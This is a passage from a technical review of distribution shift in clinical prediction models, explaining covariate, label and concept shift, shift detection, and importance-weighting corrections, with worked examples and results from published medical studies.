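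A more flexible model doesn't remove the need for a correction under label shift. In *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift*, Gogolashvili simulated a cubic relation with 200 source points and fitted quadratic and cubic models, with and without reweighting. The cubic model did as well without weights as with them under covariate shift, but under label shift both models had much larger errors without weights. Label shift changes the average outcome at a given x, so a flexible model accurately learns a source relation that is wrong for the target.

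The simulated label shift was extreme, with an average target outcome three standard deviations above the source average. Most source samples would have contained no outcome that high. The outcome was also continuous. Gogolashvili notes that for yes-or-no outcomes, the Bayes formula can correct an unweighted model after fitting, so a hospital doesn't have to refit with weights.

### Telling the two populations apart with a classifier

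To compare many predictors at once, an analyst can pool the patients, label each one "source" or "target", and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the predictors. The AUROC on patients held out from the fitting measures how different the populations are. (The same classifier can also supply importance weights, as the next section explains.)

An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no combination of predictors that distinguishes the populations. This is reassuring only if the classifier is flexible and had data from enough patients. In the earlier example of low blood pressure and fast breathing, the hospitals differed only in how often the two signs occurred together. A logistic regression without an interaction term would have an AUROC of 0.5 there, while a flexible classifier would reach 0.68.

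An AUROC near 1 means that the classifier can tell for almost every patient whether they come from the source or the target. Few source patients then resemble those in the target, so the model has to predict for kinds of patients that were rare or absent in its training data. Values in between are harder to interpret. For example, the AUROC is 0.78 for the three age groups in the previous section, although every age group occurs in both hospitals.

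A high AUROC can also have a harmless cause. For example, a laboratory may report a result in different units, which doesn't matter once someone converts them. It is worth checking which predictors the classifier relies on and repeating the test without those that don't matter for the risk. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) does something similar with heart failure patients from an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital. It drops the predictors that are uncorrelated with the model's loss, leaving 20, before testing for covariate shift.

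Tuwani and Beam (2023), in *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, used this classifier on American intensive care records. They compared hospitals in pairs, using 7 to 16 hospitals for each of three prediction tasks. A random forest distinguished the hospitals in each pair with a mean AUROC of 0.94 (standard deviation 0.046). If its scores followed two equal bell curves, it would assign about 86% of patients to the right hospital. The forest used 306 features derived from 20 clinical variables, so some of the difference may come from how the hospitals chart their patients.

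They also fitted a model at each hospital and tested it at the others. Performance fell in 87% of these transfers for predicting death and in 98% for identifying eight conditions, but in only 58% for predicting remaining length of stay. If moving a model made no difference, about half of transfers would look worse by chance, so 58% is weak evidence of harm.

Tuwani and Beam conclude that covariate shift was the main cause. Their evidence comes from prediction sets, which are lists or ranges of outcomes that should include the true one for 90% of patients. Without a correction for covariate shift, the sets missed this target in 63% of evaluations for death, 78% for the eight conditions and 60% for length of stay. Correcting for the shift by reweighting reduced these rates to 5%, 27% and 10%.

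However, reweighting also made the sets much wider, and wider sets include the true outcome more often whatever kind of shift has occurred. For death, which has only two possible outcomes, the average set grew from 1.31 outcomes to 1.64. For length of stay, the average width grew from 7.9 days to 34, although three quarters of the patients in the database left intensive care within three days. The results are compatible with covariate shift as the main cause, but they don't rule out a substantial concept shift. Tuwani and Beam suggest that concept or label shift may explain the poor results for the eight conditions.

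### Alarms for harmful shift

The classifier detects any difference in the predictors, including differences that don't make the model's predictions worse. CALD, a method introduced in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), is meant to detect only the harmful differences. It works with tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and needs no outcomes from the new patients.

CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to stay correct on a small set of source patients with known outcomes while changing its predictions for a batch of new patients. If the new patients resemble the source patients, these aims conflict and the loss on those source patients stays high, but if they differ, the model can achieve both and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in about 95% of 50 trial runs on ordinary source patients.

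Nguyen and colleagues tested two foundation models on 14 datasets. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which happened in seven datasets. With the better of the two models for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the harmful batches in six of those seven. In four of the seven datasets with harmless shifts, it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time. Choosing the better model afterwards makes the method look more reliable than it would be in practice, since a hospital wouldn't know which model to trust.

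The results were worst on the only two medical tables among the datasets, which matter most here. On the heart disease data, accuracy fell by 15.6 points and CALD raised an alarm 71% of the time, while several simpler detectors did so every time. On the data about readmission of diabetic patients, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, but CALD gave a false alarm at least 92% of the time. The simpler detectors that had caught every heart disease batch also gave false alarms on the readmission data.

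Nguyen and colleagues show why a monitor of this type can't track harm perfectly. A model's accuracy changes only if more or fewer patients belong to groups for which it makes mistakes, but the monitor also responds to changes among other patients. They exclude label shift and concept shift from the monitor's scope.

### What outcomes from the target population add

No test can rule out concept shift using patient records that lack outcomes. If only one of two hospitals has the new treatment from the earlier example, their records can still be identical except for the outcomes, so any test that ignores outcomes must give the same result for both. Someone who knows about the treatment can suspect a concept shift and use outcomes to confirm it.

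A small sample of outcomes is enough to detect a large change. In the target hospital with mostly old patients, 27% had the outcome, so 200 patients should include about 54 events, give or take 12. If a treatment halved the risk, there would be about 27 events, which is well outside that range. But the straight line from the previous section predicts 48 events, which is within the range, so 200 patients are too few to show that the prediction is wrong.

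When predictions are wrong, the hospital has to find the cause. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of death for patients over 80, but 40% of such patients at the target hospital die. The model doesn't include frailty, and a third of the source patients over 80 are frail. The table gives three possible explanations, with invented numbers.

| Explanation | Deaths in source | Deaths in target | Frail patients, source and target | Other patients, source and target |
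|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fits a straight line to a curve | 40% | 40% | not needed | not needed |
| Two thirds of the target patients are frail | 30% | 40% | 50% and 50% | 20% and 20% |
| Care is worse at the target hospital | 30% | 40% | 50% and 60% | 20% and 30% |

In the first case, the model was already wrong about these patients in the source population, but they were too rare there for anyone to notice. Nobody's risk has changed, no predictor is missing, and an analyst can find the error using the source data alone.

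In the second case, a frail patient has the same risk at both hospitals, and so does one who isn't frail. The only change is a covariate shift in frailty, but it looks like a concept shift to anyone who knows only the patients' ages. If the source researchers recorded frailty, adding it to the model would solve the problem. In the third case it wouldn't, because the risk has changed for both groups. (A later section covers the remedies.)

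Telling these cases apart requires many patients of the same kind. With 100 target patients over the age of 80, a standard test would detect the difference between 30% and 40% only a little more than half the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found an example of an omitted predictor in American census data. A boosted-tree model that predicted high income from Californian data lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. They guessed that language was involved and added a variable for English proficiency, which reduced the loss to about 2 points. The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota, so adding a predictor that improves a model for one population may not improve it for another.

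They also tested which people to collect more outcomes from. Adding 250 people from the target improved the models more when those people came from the groups whose risks differed most between the two places than when they were a random sample. Finding those groups requires some target outcomes, so a hospital would have to start with a general sample.

### Which shifts are most common

Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from each kind of shift. The method they used, which *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) also applies, compares the two populations at a shared mix of predictors, made up mainly of the kinds of people that are common in both. If Lₛ and Lₜ are the model's average losses in the source and target, and Lₛ* and Lₜ* are its losses after reweighting each population to the shared mix, then

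Lₜ − Lₛ = (Lₛ* − Lₛ) + (Lₜ* − Lₛ*) + (Lₜ − Lₜ*)

The middle term measures concept shift, because it compares people with the same predictor values in the two places. The other two terms measure covariate shift. The method doesn't show whether the model has the wrong form. In the example with three age groups, the middle term is zero, so the method would count the whole rise in the Brier score as covariate shift.

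In 87% of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for more than half of the fall. (The figure is 80% in the paper's introduction.) A 2024 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, also finds that concept shift is the most common kind of shift. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing predictors are the reason, and *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation. But the data cover income, moving house, public health insurance, taxi rides and traffic accidents, and Liu and colleagues say that medical data may behave differently.

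Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Across 15 tasks and 19 methods, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in the frequency of the outcome, and no clear relation to their measures of covariate shift or concept shift. The medical tasks include predicting death in intensive care for patients with a different type of insurance, where accuracy fell by 6.3 points, and diagnosing diabetes in people of a different race, where it fell by 4.5.

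This correlation is weaker evidence for label shift than it seems, because Gardner and colleagues use the term for any change in the frequency of the outcome, which covariate shift or concept shift can also cause. Part of the correlation may also arise because accuracy depends on how common the outcome is. For example, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 95% accurate when 5% of patients die and 85% accurate when 15% do. The two studies can therefore both be right. A change in a predictor missing from the model could alter both the frequency of the outcome and the risk among patients with the same values of the model's predictors.

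The measured differences between two populations may indicate how large the unmeasured ones are. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined 680 replications of social science experiments at 65 sites. Adjusting for participants' age, sex, education and similar characteristics did not fully explain why results differed between sites. But on a standardised scale, the remaining concept shift was often smaller than the covariate shift, so the covariate shift could serve as a rough upper limit on the concept shift.

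The sites in these projects all tried to follow the same protocol. Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold when recruitment changes, for example from students to middle-aged people. A hospital that applies a model from a research study to its ordinary patients is probably closer to that situation, so it shouldn't rely on such a limit in place of outcome data.

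## How to reweight the training data towards the new patients

If the main difference between two populations is a covariate shift, an analyst can refit the model with each source patient counted in proportion to an importance weight. If a type of patient is five times as common in the target as in the source, each source patient of that type counts five times, so the fit depends more on the kinds of patients the hospital will see. The analyst needs the source patients' individual records, so a hospital that has only a published formula can't do this. The hospital also needs the predictors for its own patients, but not their outcomes.

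### The weighting identity

Let pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) be the shares of source and target patients with predictor values x, and let L be the model's loss for a patient. The hospital wants to minimise the average loss over its own patients, Eₜ[L]. It can write this average in terms of source patients:

Eₜ[L] = Σ pₜ(x) × Eₜ[L given x]

= Σ pₜ(x) × Eₛ[L given x]

= Σ pₛ(x) × [pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)] × Eₛ[L given x]

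= Eₛ[w(X) L], where w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x)

The second line assumes covariate shift, which makes a given model's average loss the same in both populations for patients with the same predictors. The third line divides by pₛ(x), so it assumes overlap, meaning that pₛ(x) is not zero for any kind of patient in the target. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure dataset that includes only men, which no weights can make representative of a population that includes women. Source patients of a kind that never occurs in the target cause no problem, because they get a weight of zero.

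In the three-age-group example, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the youngest group, 0.4/0.4 = 1 for the middle group and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the oldest. The identity holds for any quantity, so we can check it with the average risk. The weighted source average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10% + 0.4 × 1 × 15% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 27%, which is the true average in the target population.

A more general version of the identity uses the ratio of the joint distributions of predictors and outcome. It doesn't need covariate shift, but estimating that ratio generally takes outcomes from the target. (The preprint by Dockès and colleagues prints this version with the source and target averages exchanged. In the age example, that formula would give an average risk of 106%.)

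### Which variables the weights should use

The weights should account for every variable that affects the outcome and differs between the populations, even if the final model leaves it out. In the earlier example of patients over 80, a third of the source patients and two thirds of the target patients were frail, and the risk of death was 50% for frail patients and 20% for the others. Frail source patients get a weight of 2 and the others 0.5, so the weighted risk is 1/3 × 2 × 50% + 2/3 × 0.5 × 20% = 40%, as at the target hospital. A model that uses only age would then be right on average for these patients, though it would still predict the same risk for frail patients as for others of the same age. This reweighting works only if both hospitals recorded frailty.

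The weights should not depend on a variable that differs between the populations but is unrelated to the outcome and the other predictors. Dockès and colleagues warn that including one makes the weights more variable without removing any bias. For example, if 90% of source patients and 10% of target patients filled in the older of two admission forms, including the form would multiply the weights of source patients with the newer form by 9 and those of the rest by 1/9.

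### From a classifier to weights

The source-versus-target classifier from the previous section can supply the weights. Its odds depend on how many patients of each sort the analyst pooled, so they need an adjustment:

w(x) = [P(target given x) / P(source given x)] × (source patients / target patients)

Suppose the analyst pools 1,000 source patients and 500 target patients. The oldest group contains 100 from the source and 250 from the target, so an accurate classifier gives these patients a 71% probability of coming from the target. The odds are 2.5, and multiplying by 1,000/500 to adjust for the different sample sizes gives the weight of 5. This adjustment multiplies every weight by the same number, so it doesn't affect an ordinary regression. It does affect a penalized regression, because larger weights make the penalty relatively weaker.

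The classifier has to be well calibrated, and good ranking is not enough. If it gave the oldest patients a probability of 90% instead of 71%, the odds would be 9 and the weight 18. Overfitting causes this sort of error, so it is safer to calculate each patient's weight with a classifier fitted to other patients.

The sample of target patients also has to be large enough. If the hospital had records for only 40 of its patients, 20 of them in the oldest group, the 95% interval for that group's share would run from about 35% to 65%, and the group's weight could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5.

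When the source patients are volunteers from the target population, each patient's weight is proportional to one divided by their probability of taking part. If half of the invited 50-year-olds joined a study but only a tenth of the 80-year-olds did, each 80-year-old in the study should count five times as much as each 50-year-old.

### Checking that the weighted source resembles the target

The weighted source averages should match the target averages. The average age group is 0.6 in the source and 1.4 in the target, and weighting raises the source average to 0.4 × 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1.4.

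Matching the average of each predictor is not enough, as the earlier example of low blood pressure and fast breathing shows. Each sign occurred in 20% of patients at both hospitals, but 4% of patients had both signs at the first hospital and 16% did at the second. A logistic classifier without an interaction term would give every patient a weight of 1, and the averages would still match. The correct weights for moving from the first hospital to the second are 4 for patients with both signs, 0.25 for those with one and 1.19 for those with neither. With these weights, a linear regression adds 18 percentage points for each sign instead of 8. The analyst should therefore also compare the averages of the products of predictors, and the averages of their squares to detect differences in spread.

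### Other ways to estimate the weights

Instead of using the classifier, the analyst could estimate pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) separately and divide pₜ(x) by pₛ(x). Kato and colleagues point out that the division magnifies the errors in both estimates. If the oldest group made up 10% of the source but the analyst estimated 5%, the group's weight would double. With ten predictors, most combinations of values are rare, so errors of this size would be common.

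Kernel mean matching directly chooses weights so that the weighted source patients match the target patients on the averages of a large set of functions of the predictors. The kernel, a similarity formula like the one in kernel ridge regression, determines these functions.

Direct ratio estimation instead looks for a function s(x) that is as close as possible to the true weight. The version that Kato and colleagues use minimises

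½ × (source average of s²) − (target average of s) + penalty

where the penalty discourages irregular functions. The true weight doesn't appear in this formula, but the weighting identity explains why it works. The target average of s equals the source average of w × s, so the first two terms equal half the mean squared difference between s and w in the source, minus a constant. For a suitable family of functions, the computer finds the minimum by solving a set of linear equations.

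### Weights from a published table

Hospitals often can't share patient records, but many published studies include a table of average patient characteristics. El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, use such tables to weight the patients in a dataset they do have. Usually many different sets of weights reproduce the published averages, and they choose the set closest to equal weights. With their main measure of closeness, each weight has the form

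w ∝ exp(ν₁z₁ + ν₂z₂ + …)

where the z's are the characteristics in the table and the computer chooses the ν's to match the averages. In the age example, the target's average age group of 1.4 would be enough to recover the weights of 0.2, 1 and 5 exactly, because their logarithms happen to rise in equal steps. In the example with two signs, the method would correct nothing, because both hospitals would publish the same averages.

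El-Hay and Yanover aimed to estimate how well an existing model would perform elsewhere. They did not refit models with the weights, though an analyst could. In simulations with 5,000 patients, the AUROC was about 0.84 in the original population and 0.73 in the new one. Their estimate of the new AUROC was off by 0.011 on average when the correlations between predictors changed little, and by 0.043 when they changed a lot. The method used separate averages for patients with and without the outcome, so it needed some published information about outcomes in the new population.

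They then used British primary care records to estimate how well stroke risk scores perform in other databases for women with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. For one score, ATRIA, the estimate's 95% interval included the reported AUROC in three of six databases. In two others, the interval missed the reported AUROC, but the estimate was closer to it than the AUROC in the British records was.

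The method can expose some failures of overlap. If 5% of the target patients take a drug that no source patient takes, no set of weights can reproduce that figure. But weights that reproduce every published average don't prove overlap, because the source patients may lack a combination of characteristics that the table doesn't mention.

### How many patients are left

Weighting makes the model depend more on some patients than on others, which increases its random error. The effective sample size measures the loss. If outcomes have variance σ², a weighted average of them has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², while an ordinary average of m patients has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

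m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

In the age example, 500 of the 1,000 source patients have a weight of 0.2, 400 have a weight of 1, and the 100 oldest have a weight of 5, which gives them half of the total weight. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,920, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,920, or about 342. If the weights also accounted for the irrelevant admission form, the effective sample size would fall to about 42.

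The number of events often limits a clinical model more than the total number of patients does, and the same formula can be applied to just the patients who had the outcome. The 1,000 source patients include about 150 events, which count as about 69 after weighting. If about 69 unweighted events would be too few to fit the model, the weighted data are also too small.

The effective sample size is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that all outcomes are equally variable. Here the heavily weighted patients have the least predictable outcomes, and the weighted line has about as much random error as a line fitted to 290 patients drawn from the target population.

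### Fitting and validating the weighted model

The weighted regression minimises the average of wᵢ × L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), and most statistical software can fit it. For least squares, the slope is the weighted covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the weighted variance of the predictor. In the age example, with plenty of data, the weighted line matches the target's own best line, so its mean squared gap in the target is 0.0018 instead of 0.0050. It predicts a risk of 38.2% for the oldest patients, who would now qualify for the treatment offered above 35%. A weighted logistic regression would likewise recover the target's best logistic regression.

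Weighting helps only in the target population. In the source population, it increases the line's gap from 0.0018 to 0.0050, so the source hospital should keep the original model.

Software that counts a patient with a weight of 5 as five separate patients reports standard errors that are too small. The sandwich formula described earlier avoids this error if the analyst includes the weights in it, although its usual form treats the weights as known.

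Ordinary cross-validation repeatedly fits the model to most of the source patients and tests it on the rest. Because the test patients come from the source population, it wrongly favors the unweighted line here. Weighted cross-validation multiplies each test patient's loss by that patient's importance weight, so by the weighting identity the average estimates the loss in the target. The analyst can weight the Brier score and AUROC in the same way. Like the weighted fit, these estimates depend on a few patients with large weights, and they are wrong if the weights are wrong or the risks have changed.

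### Using milder weights

An analyst can accept a partial correction in return for less random error, either by raising each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1 or by trimming the weights at a set maximum. Setting λ to 0 gives an unweighted regression, 1 gives full weighting, and ½ replaces each weight with its square root. The table compares these options in the age example. Its last two columns add the random error for source samples of 200 and 1,000 patients. These calculations use a large-sample approximation and assume that the analyst knows the correct weights.

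| Weighting | Weights | Predicted risks | Effective size of 1,000 | Gap in target, unlimited data | Gap, 200 patients | Gap, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 8.2%, 19.5%, 30.9% | 1,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0082 | 0.0056 |
| Exponent ½ | 0.45, 1, 2.24 | 5.3%, 20.3%, 35.3% | 718 | 0.0025 | 0.0069 | 0.0033 |
| Maximum of 2 | 0.2, 1, 2 | 2.0%, 19.0%, 36.0% | 598 | 0.0021 | 0.0069 | 0.0030 |
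| Full | 0.2, 1, 5 | 0.9%, 19.5%, 38.2% | 342 | 0.0018 | 0.0077 | 0.0030 |

The square-root weights remove most of the avoidable error and keep more than twice the effective sample size of the full weights. Of the three exponents, 0 is best with fewer than about 100 source patients, ½ with about 100 to 450, and 1 with more. A maximum weight of 2 does well at both sample sizes in the table, but an analyst with real data wouldn't know in advance to choose 2.

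The best exponent depends on things the analyst can't observe directly, such as how curved the true relation is. One of the two established ways to choose it is the criterion from *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which adapts Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for comparing models. It takes the model's fully weighted loss on the source patients and adds a penalty, because the model was fitted to those same patients and will look better on them than it should. The analyst calculates this total for several exponents and chooses the exponent with the lowest.

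The alternative is weighted cross-validation. The analyst fits the model with exponents from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and tests each version on held-out patients. The test must use the full weights, whatever exponent the fit used, because the aim is to estimate the loss in the target population. This works for both logistic regression and least squares, and can also be used to choose the maximum for trimmed weights.

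### Averaging over exponents

Both methods choose a single exponent, and in a small sample that choice may be largely due to chance. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed fitting the model with a range of exponents and averaging the coefficients. The average of several linear formulas is also a linear formula, so it is as readable as any of them.

The method gives each version a share in the average, and chooses the shares that minimise

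(mean squared difference from the fully weighted predictions) + φ × (mean covariance with the fully weighted predictions)

with both means taken over the target patients. The fully weighted predictions are roughly right on average but noisy. The first term therefore keeps the averaged model close to them, and the second discourages it from copying their noise. With φ = 2, the total is an approximately unbiased estimate of the error in the target, apart from a constant. Zhang and colleagues prefer a larger penalty, the logarithm of the sample size. They prove that in large samples the method does as well as the best possible set of shares if the model is misspecified. If the model has the right form, the larger penalty makes the average converge to the unweighted regression, which is then the most precise choice.

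The main simulation had six predictors, and the outcome depended partly on cubic terms and an interaction that the linear model left out. It used 50 to 200 source patients and 1,000 target patients without outcomes. Unweighted regression did well when the sample was small and the outcome noisy, and stronger weighting did better as the noise decreased. The averaging method stayed competitive throughout.

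They also tested it on American birth certificates, using 2016 data to predict birth weight in 2024 with a linear model of 20 predictors, such as the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they measured the gap in error between each of ten methods and the best one. With 50 source births, the average gap was 0.0103 kg² for averaging, 0.0110 for weighted cross-validation, 0.0112 for no weighting and 0.0142 for full weighting. With 200, the gaps were 0.0005, 0.0007, 0.0009 and 0.0010, in the same order. Averaging had the smallest average gap at every sample size they tried.

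These differences are too small for a parent or doctor to notice, since birth weights have a variance of roughly 0.3 kg². The more useful result may be that, at all four sample sizes, full weighting was worse than no weighting. Trimming the weights at their 90th percentile hardly helped, and for 50 births the figure was 0.0142, the same as for full weighting. The theory covers only linear models fitted by least squares, so an analyst who wants a logistic regression would have to choose an exponent by cross-validation.

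### Protection against wrong weights

The methods so far rely on correct weights. An augmented estimator adds a second model, which predicts the outcome from all the recorded variables. The estimator gives the right answer in large samples if either the weights or this outcome model is correct.

The average risk in the age example shows how it works. Suppose the outcome model is wrong and makes the same predictions as the unweighted line, which average 24.1% over the target patients, 2.9 points too low. The augmented estimator then adds the weighted average of the outcome model's errors in the source, where the outcomes are known:

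0.5 × 0.2 × (10% − 8.2%) + 0.4 × 1 × (15% − 19.5%) + 0.1 × 5 × (40% − 30.9%) = 2.9%

The total is the correct 27%. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors are zero on average in every age group, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 27%. But if the outcome model is the unweighted line and every weight is 1, the correction is zero when it should be 2.9 points, and the estimate stays at 24.1%.

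Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Transfer Regression Learning with Semi-non-parametric Nuisance Models*, apply this idea to the coefficients of a regression. They solve

(source average of w × a × [y − m(x)]) + (target average of a × [m(x) − r(a)]) = 0

Here m(x) is the outcome model's prediction from all the variables x, and r(a) is the simple model's prediction from a subset of them, a. There is one equation for each predictor in the simple model and one for the constant. In effect, the analyst fits the simple model to the outcome model's predictions for the target patients, then corrects for the outcome model's errors.

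One reason to fit a good outcome model and then use it only to fit a simpler one is that the hospital wants a formula its staff can read. Liu and colleagues add that the outcome model can use information that is too expensive to collect routinely or that becomes available only after the prediction is due.

In a simulation, Kato and colleagues, who propose a similar estimator, fitted a straight-line model to a curved relation using 1,000 source observations. The mean squared error in the target population was 7.3 without weights, 3.8 with weights and 3.1 with the augmented estimator. About 1.0 of this was noise that no model could predict. Neither weighting nor augmentation can remove the error that comes from approximating a curve with a straight line, and a flexible model on its own had an error of only 1.03. When the simple model had the right form, the augmented estimator was slightly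 worse than ordinary regression, with an error of 1.08 compared with 1.01.

The outcome model and the classifier also need enough data. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of the augmented estimator in simulations with 500 source patients. The version they recommend uses linear terms for most variables and a curve for one. Its coefficients had a typical error of 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 for two versions that used fully flexible models. A version with only linear terms did about as well when the curve was unnecessary, but its error reached 0.21 when both the weights and the outcome model needed one.

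### An application to rheumatoid arthritis records

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on health records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They wanted a model to identify which patients from 2016 really had rheumatoid arthritis, since a diagnosis code is not always reliable. Reviewers had read the charts of 200 patients from 2009, but by 2016 the hospitals had changed their record system and their diagnosis codes.

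The simple model was a logistic regression with four predictors. One was the patient's total use of healthcare, and the other three came from doctors' notes, such as how often the notes mentioned rheumatoid arthritis. The researchers expected the new system to affect the notes less than the diagnosis codes. The weights and the outcome model used five more variables, including age, sex and the number of diagnosis codes for the disease.

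To test the result, reviewers read the charts of 150 patients from 2016, and the researchers fitted the same four-predictor regression to these patients as a benchmark. The unadjusted 2009 model classified 5% of patients differently from the benchmark, while the augmented model classified 1% differently. Augmentation also reduced the mean squared difference between the model's predicted risks and the benchmark's, divided by the mean square of the benchmark's risks, from 0.052 to 0.011. The AUROC was 0.908 for the unadjusted model, 0.916 for the augmented model and 0.922 for the benchmark.

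The differences in AUROC are too small to be informative with 150 patients, and the benchmark also has random error. The comparison doesn't include a regression that uses the weights alone, so it doesn't show how much the outcome model contributed. The results depended heavily on which models the estimator used. With only linear terms, the relative difference from the benchmark was 0.048, hardly better than with no adjustment. One of the two fully flexible versions was worse than no adjustment, at 0.064.

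## How well reweighting has worked on medical data

Reweighting works well in the age example, which has a pure covariate shift and correct weights. On real records, it has helped simple models in several experiments where researchers created the shift by dividing people according to a recorded predictor. Gains between real hospitals have been smaller and less certain. Flexible models usually gained less from reweighting, but they often did better without it than simple models did with it.

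### Smoking in UK Biobank

Dockès and colleagues used UK Biobank data to predict whether participants smoked. In a preliminary analysis of 6,000 people, they identified the 30 most useful predictors, then dropped a recorded diagnosis of a tobacco disorder because it revealed whether a person smoked. The other 29 included lung function, coffee and alcohol intake, white blood cell count and age.

They then drew two samples of 100,000 from the remaining participants. In the young sample, 90% of people came from the youngest fifth of the cohort and 10% from the oldest fifth. In the old sample, the proportions were reversed. They fitted each model to 90,000 people from one sample and tested it on people from the same sample or the other one. This is a pure covariate shift, because the samples differ only in how the researchers selected people by age, and age is one of the predictors.

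The simple model was a linear support vector classifier, which, like logistic regression, classifies people by a weighted sum of their predictors. The flexible model was boosted trees. Both did worse when the fitting and test samples had different age mixes. Reweighting improved the linear model in that situation but made the boosted trees worse, though they still did much better than the linear model in every comparison.

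Reweighting the young sample to match the old one gives each older person a weight of 9 and each younger person a weight of 1/9, which reduces the effective sample size from 90,000 to about 11,000. That is still plenty for a linear model with 29 predictors, but boosted trees can learn more detail from a larger sample.

Dockès and colleagues also tested a popular alternative, removing from each predictor the part that age explains. This made both models worse whether or not the age mix changed, because it also removed information about who smokes.

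### Sepsis and blood pressure

Gao, Mar and Chen (2021), in *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift*, tried to detect sepsis from six vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. They used American intensive care records from 1,431 patients with sepsis and 1,600 randomly chosen patients without it. The records lacked accurate dates and locations, so the researchers couldn't separate patients by period or region. Instead, they used a clustering algorithm to divide the patients into two groups by blood pressure, then fitted the models to one group and tested them on the other.

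They compared four ways of estimating the weights. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC, followed by the Brier score.

| Weights | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673, 0.250 | 0.773, 0.185 | 0.694, 0.210 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.684, 0.211 | 0.791, 0.182 | 0.706, 0.236 |
| Direct ratio estimation | 0.707, 0.224 | 0.778, 0.184 | 0.715, 0.234 |
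| Random forest classifier | 0.676, 0.233 | 0.773, 0.185 | 0.715, 0.207 |
| Logistic classifier | 0.680, 0.235 | 0.782, 0.182 | 0.711, 0.209 |
| Both groups pooled, no shift | 0.790, 0.186 | 0.820, 0.174 | 0.802, 0.180 |

Without weights, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.250, the same as predicting a 50% risk for everyone. Weighting helped. Direct ratio estimation gave the best AUROC, closing 29% of the gap between the unweighted and pooled models, while kernel mean matching gave the best Brier score, closing 61% of the gap on that measure. These figures are optimistic because an analyst would have to choose one method in advance.

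The unweighted random forest had a better AUROC and Brier score than any version of the logistic regression. Weighting improved its AUROC by at most 0.018 and its Brier score by at most 0.003, and the reported intervals with and without weights overlapped. Every weighting method raised the neural network's AUROC, but two made its Brier score clearly worse. Gao and colleagues suggest this happened because they tuned the models for AUROC.

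The pooled row is only a rough guide to what a perfect correction could achieve, because it comes from cross-validation on all the patients, a different and possibly easier mix than the test group. The patient counts in another of the paper's experiments imply that the fitting group had 2,859 of the 3,031 patients. That would leave only about 172 test patients, and the 95% interval for an AUROC would extend nearly 0.09 either way. Comparisons between models on the same patients are more precise, but a difference of 0.034 could still be largely chance.

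The shift was also artificial. Hospitals don't usually differ only in their patients' blood pressure, and dividing patients by a predictor guarantees that the risk for given vital signs is the same in both groups. To test a concept shift, Gao and colleagues replaced the outcomes of some test patients with outcomes from an unrelated model. Logistic regression's AUROC was 0.394 without weights and between 0.364 and 0.385 with them. Weighting could not have helped in this test, because the predictors had the same distribution in the training and test sets, so the correct weights were all equal.

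### Why flexible models gain little

Reweighting helps a misspecified model by moving its unavoidable errors away from the kinds of patients who are common in the target population. A model that already fits every kind of patient has no such errors to move, but the weights still increase its random error.

This added error is easy to calculate for a straight line. If the true risks in the three age groups were 10%, 20% and 30%, instead of 10%, 15% and 40%, a straight line would fit them exactly. With 1,000 source patients, the unweighted line's mean squared gap in the target would then be about 0.0006. Full weighting would raise it to about 0.0011 and bring no benefit, because both lines are right on average.

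Weighting doesn't harm a model that estimates each age group's risk separately, because everyone in a group has the same weight and the weights cancel out when the model averages that group's outcomes. Boosted trees are only partly protected. They can fit different patterns in young and old people, but they also use data from one group to predict for the other. In UK Biobank, weighting almost removed the younger people from the fit, so the trees had less data to learn from.

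*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues that supports this account. Weighting greatly reduced the mean squared error when the prediction model had the wrong form, but brought minimal benefit when the form was right.

A flexible model can still benefit from reweighting if it has not captured the true relation between the predictors and the outcome. This was probably the case for the neural network in the sepsis study, since its unweighted AUROC was 0.079 lower than the random forest's.

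### Weights that fade during training

The effect of weights on a neural network can also fade as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the weights.

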